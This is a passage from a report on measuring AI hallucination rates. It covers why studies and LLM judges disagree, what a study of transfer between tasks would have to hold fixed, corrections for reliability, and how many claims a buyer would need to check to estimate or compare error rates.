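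No one can say exactly how much of the gap between 1.1% and 9.4% comes from the questions, the harness or the checker, because all three changed at once. The easiest test would be to run both checkers on the same saved list of links. Any part of the gap that the checkers didn't explain would have to come from the questions or the harness.

### Automatic graders disagree with each other

Two studies can also reach different results because their graders detect different errors. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of automatic measure, from simple word overlap to GPT-4 as a judge, on four data sets and 37 models, all now old. Most of the measures correlated weakly with one another, and some did well on one data set but no better than guessing on another.

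Critic, a classifier trained on dialogues, scored 0.83 for agreement with human labels on one set of dialogues and 0.49 on another, where guessing would score about 0.5. A measure based on similarity of meaning scored 0.43 on one data set and 0.83 on another. GPT-4's scores varied least, from 0.66 to 0.84.

Agreement between measures can also be misleading. On two of the data sets, a pair of measures agreed on the correct label over 80% of the time, but only because both labelled every answer as hallucinated and most of the answers were. Cohen's kappa corrects for this problem. A tester who uses one automatic grader to confirm another should therefore check that both can also recognise a sound answer.

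Switching between newer LLM judges seems to change models' scores more than their ranking. Qiu and colleagues graded the same answers with two judges. Average scores for locating errors were 0.37 with one and 0.32 with the other, but the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.99.

*DREAM* (2026) shows that the level can change much more. It used three judges to score three research agents. On one metric, the agent Smolagents Open DR scored 9 out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 13 with Kimi K2.5 and 61 with DeepSeek V3.2. The agent ranked second with every judge, but the order was easy to preserve because there were only three agents and their scores were far apart.

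Hallucination rates also vary with the wording of a question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that changes to the prompt affected results on several hallucination benchmarks, across many families of models. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded questions that models had answered wrongly to see which errors would disappear. They needed about ten versions of a question before their classification of the errors became reasonably stable. Only 35% of the 91 hallucination papers they examined defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, so many published rates mix confident mistakes with answers in which the model admitted doubt.

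### What a test of transfer would have to hold fixed

To settle the question, a study would need to test the same models on several tasks and change nothing else. Each model would keep the same version, reasoning effort, search engine, page reader and limit on tool calls. The limit on tool calls matters because support rates fell as Onweller and colleagues raised it. The testers would also have to use one rule for splitting text into claims, treat abstentions the same way, and run all the tests within a few weeks.

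Researchers comparing tasks would also need to use equally obscure sources for each, for example by choosing legal cases and research papers with similar citation counts. Otherwise, a difference in rates between law and research might only reflect how well known the sources were. Researchers should also ask each question in several wordings.

A single judge would still not guarantee equal treatment, because it might be more accurate in one field than another. Fan and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of its verdicts about content, but they checked this only on research questions. A tester would have to repeat the check in every field.

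The study would also need two separate sets of questions for each task. If two sets of legal questions put the models in different orders, nobody should expect law to predict medicine perfectly. Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability of the tests allows for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of task A × reliability of task B)

Reliability here is the correlation between the tools' hallucination rates on the two sets of questions for the same task. If medicine and code each had a reliability of 0.9, correcting for noise would raise the observed correlation between them from 0.72 to 0.80. If each had a reliability of 0.75, the corrected correlation would be 0.96, and nearly all of the apparent disagreement between the two tasks would be noise.

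A small sample of tasks can be enough to reproduce a benchmark's own ranking of models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) drew random subsets of tasks from several agent benchmarks and compared the model rankings they produced with the rankings from all the tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.93 with 15 tasks per benchmark and 0.98 with 30. Predicting how models will rank on a different task is harder.

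The number of independent models is a harder limit. Even if the 15 configurations in *HALLUHARD* were unrelated, a correlation of 0.72 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.9. With 30 unrelated models, the interval would still be about 0.5 to 0.9, and there may not be 30 developers whose models are good enough to matter and independently trained. Testers would also have to run every model in at least two harnesses to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

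### How many answers a buyer has to check

A buyer who cares about one task can avoid the problem of transfer by testing the tool on that task. The number of claims to check depends on the expected rate *p* and the acceptable margin of error *e*:

number of claims = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

A law firm that expects about 20% of a tool's claims to lack support, and wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus five percentage points, would need to check 246 claims (3.84 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.0025). This assumes each claim comes from a different answer.

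Checking several claims per answer means the firm needs fewer questions, but each claim adds less information because errors in the same answer tend to occur together. With *m* claims per answer and a correlation of *r* between them, the firm should multiply the total number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1.8 times as many claims, or 443 from 89 answers. In Fan and colleagues' study, annotators took around ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims from research answers. At that pace, 443 claims would take about 37 hours.

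Comparing two tools takes more answers, and how many depends mainly on the difference between their rates. This table gives the number needed from each tool for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, again with five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2.

| True rates of the two tools | Claims per tool | Answers per tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 353 | 71 |
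| 20% and 15% | 1,623 | 325 |

Giving both tools the same questions would usually reduce these numbers, because hard questions would then count against both. The firm should draw the questions from its own past work, include some whose answers are not in the tool's collection, and decide how to count abstentions before it sees any results.
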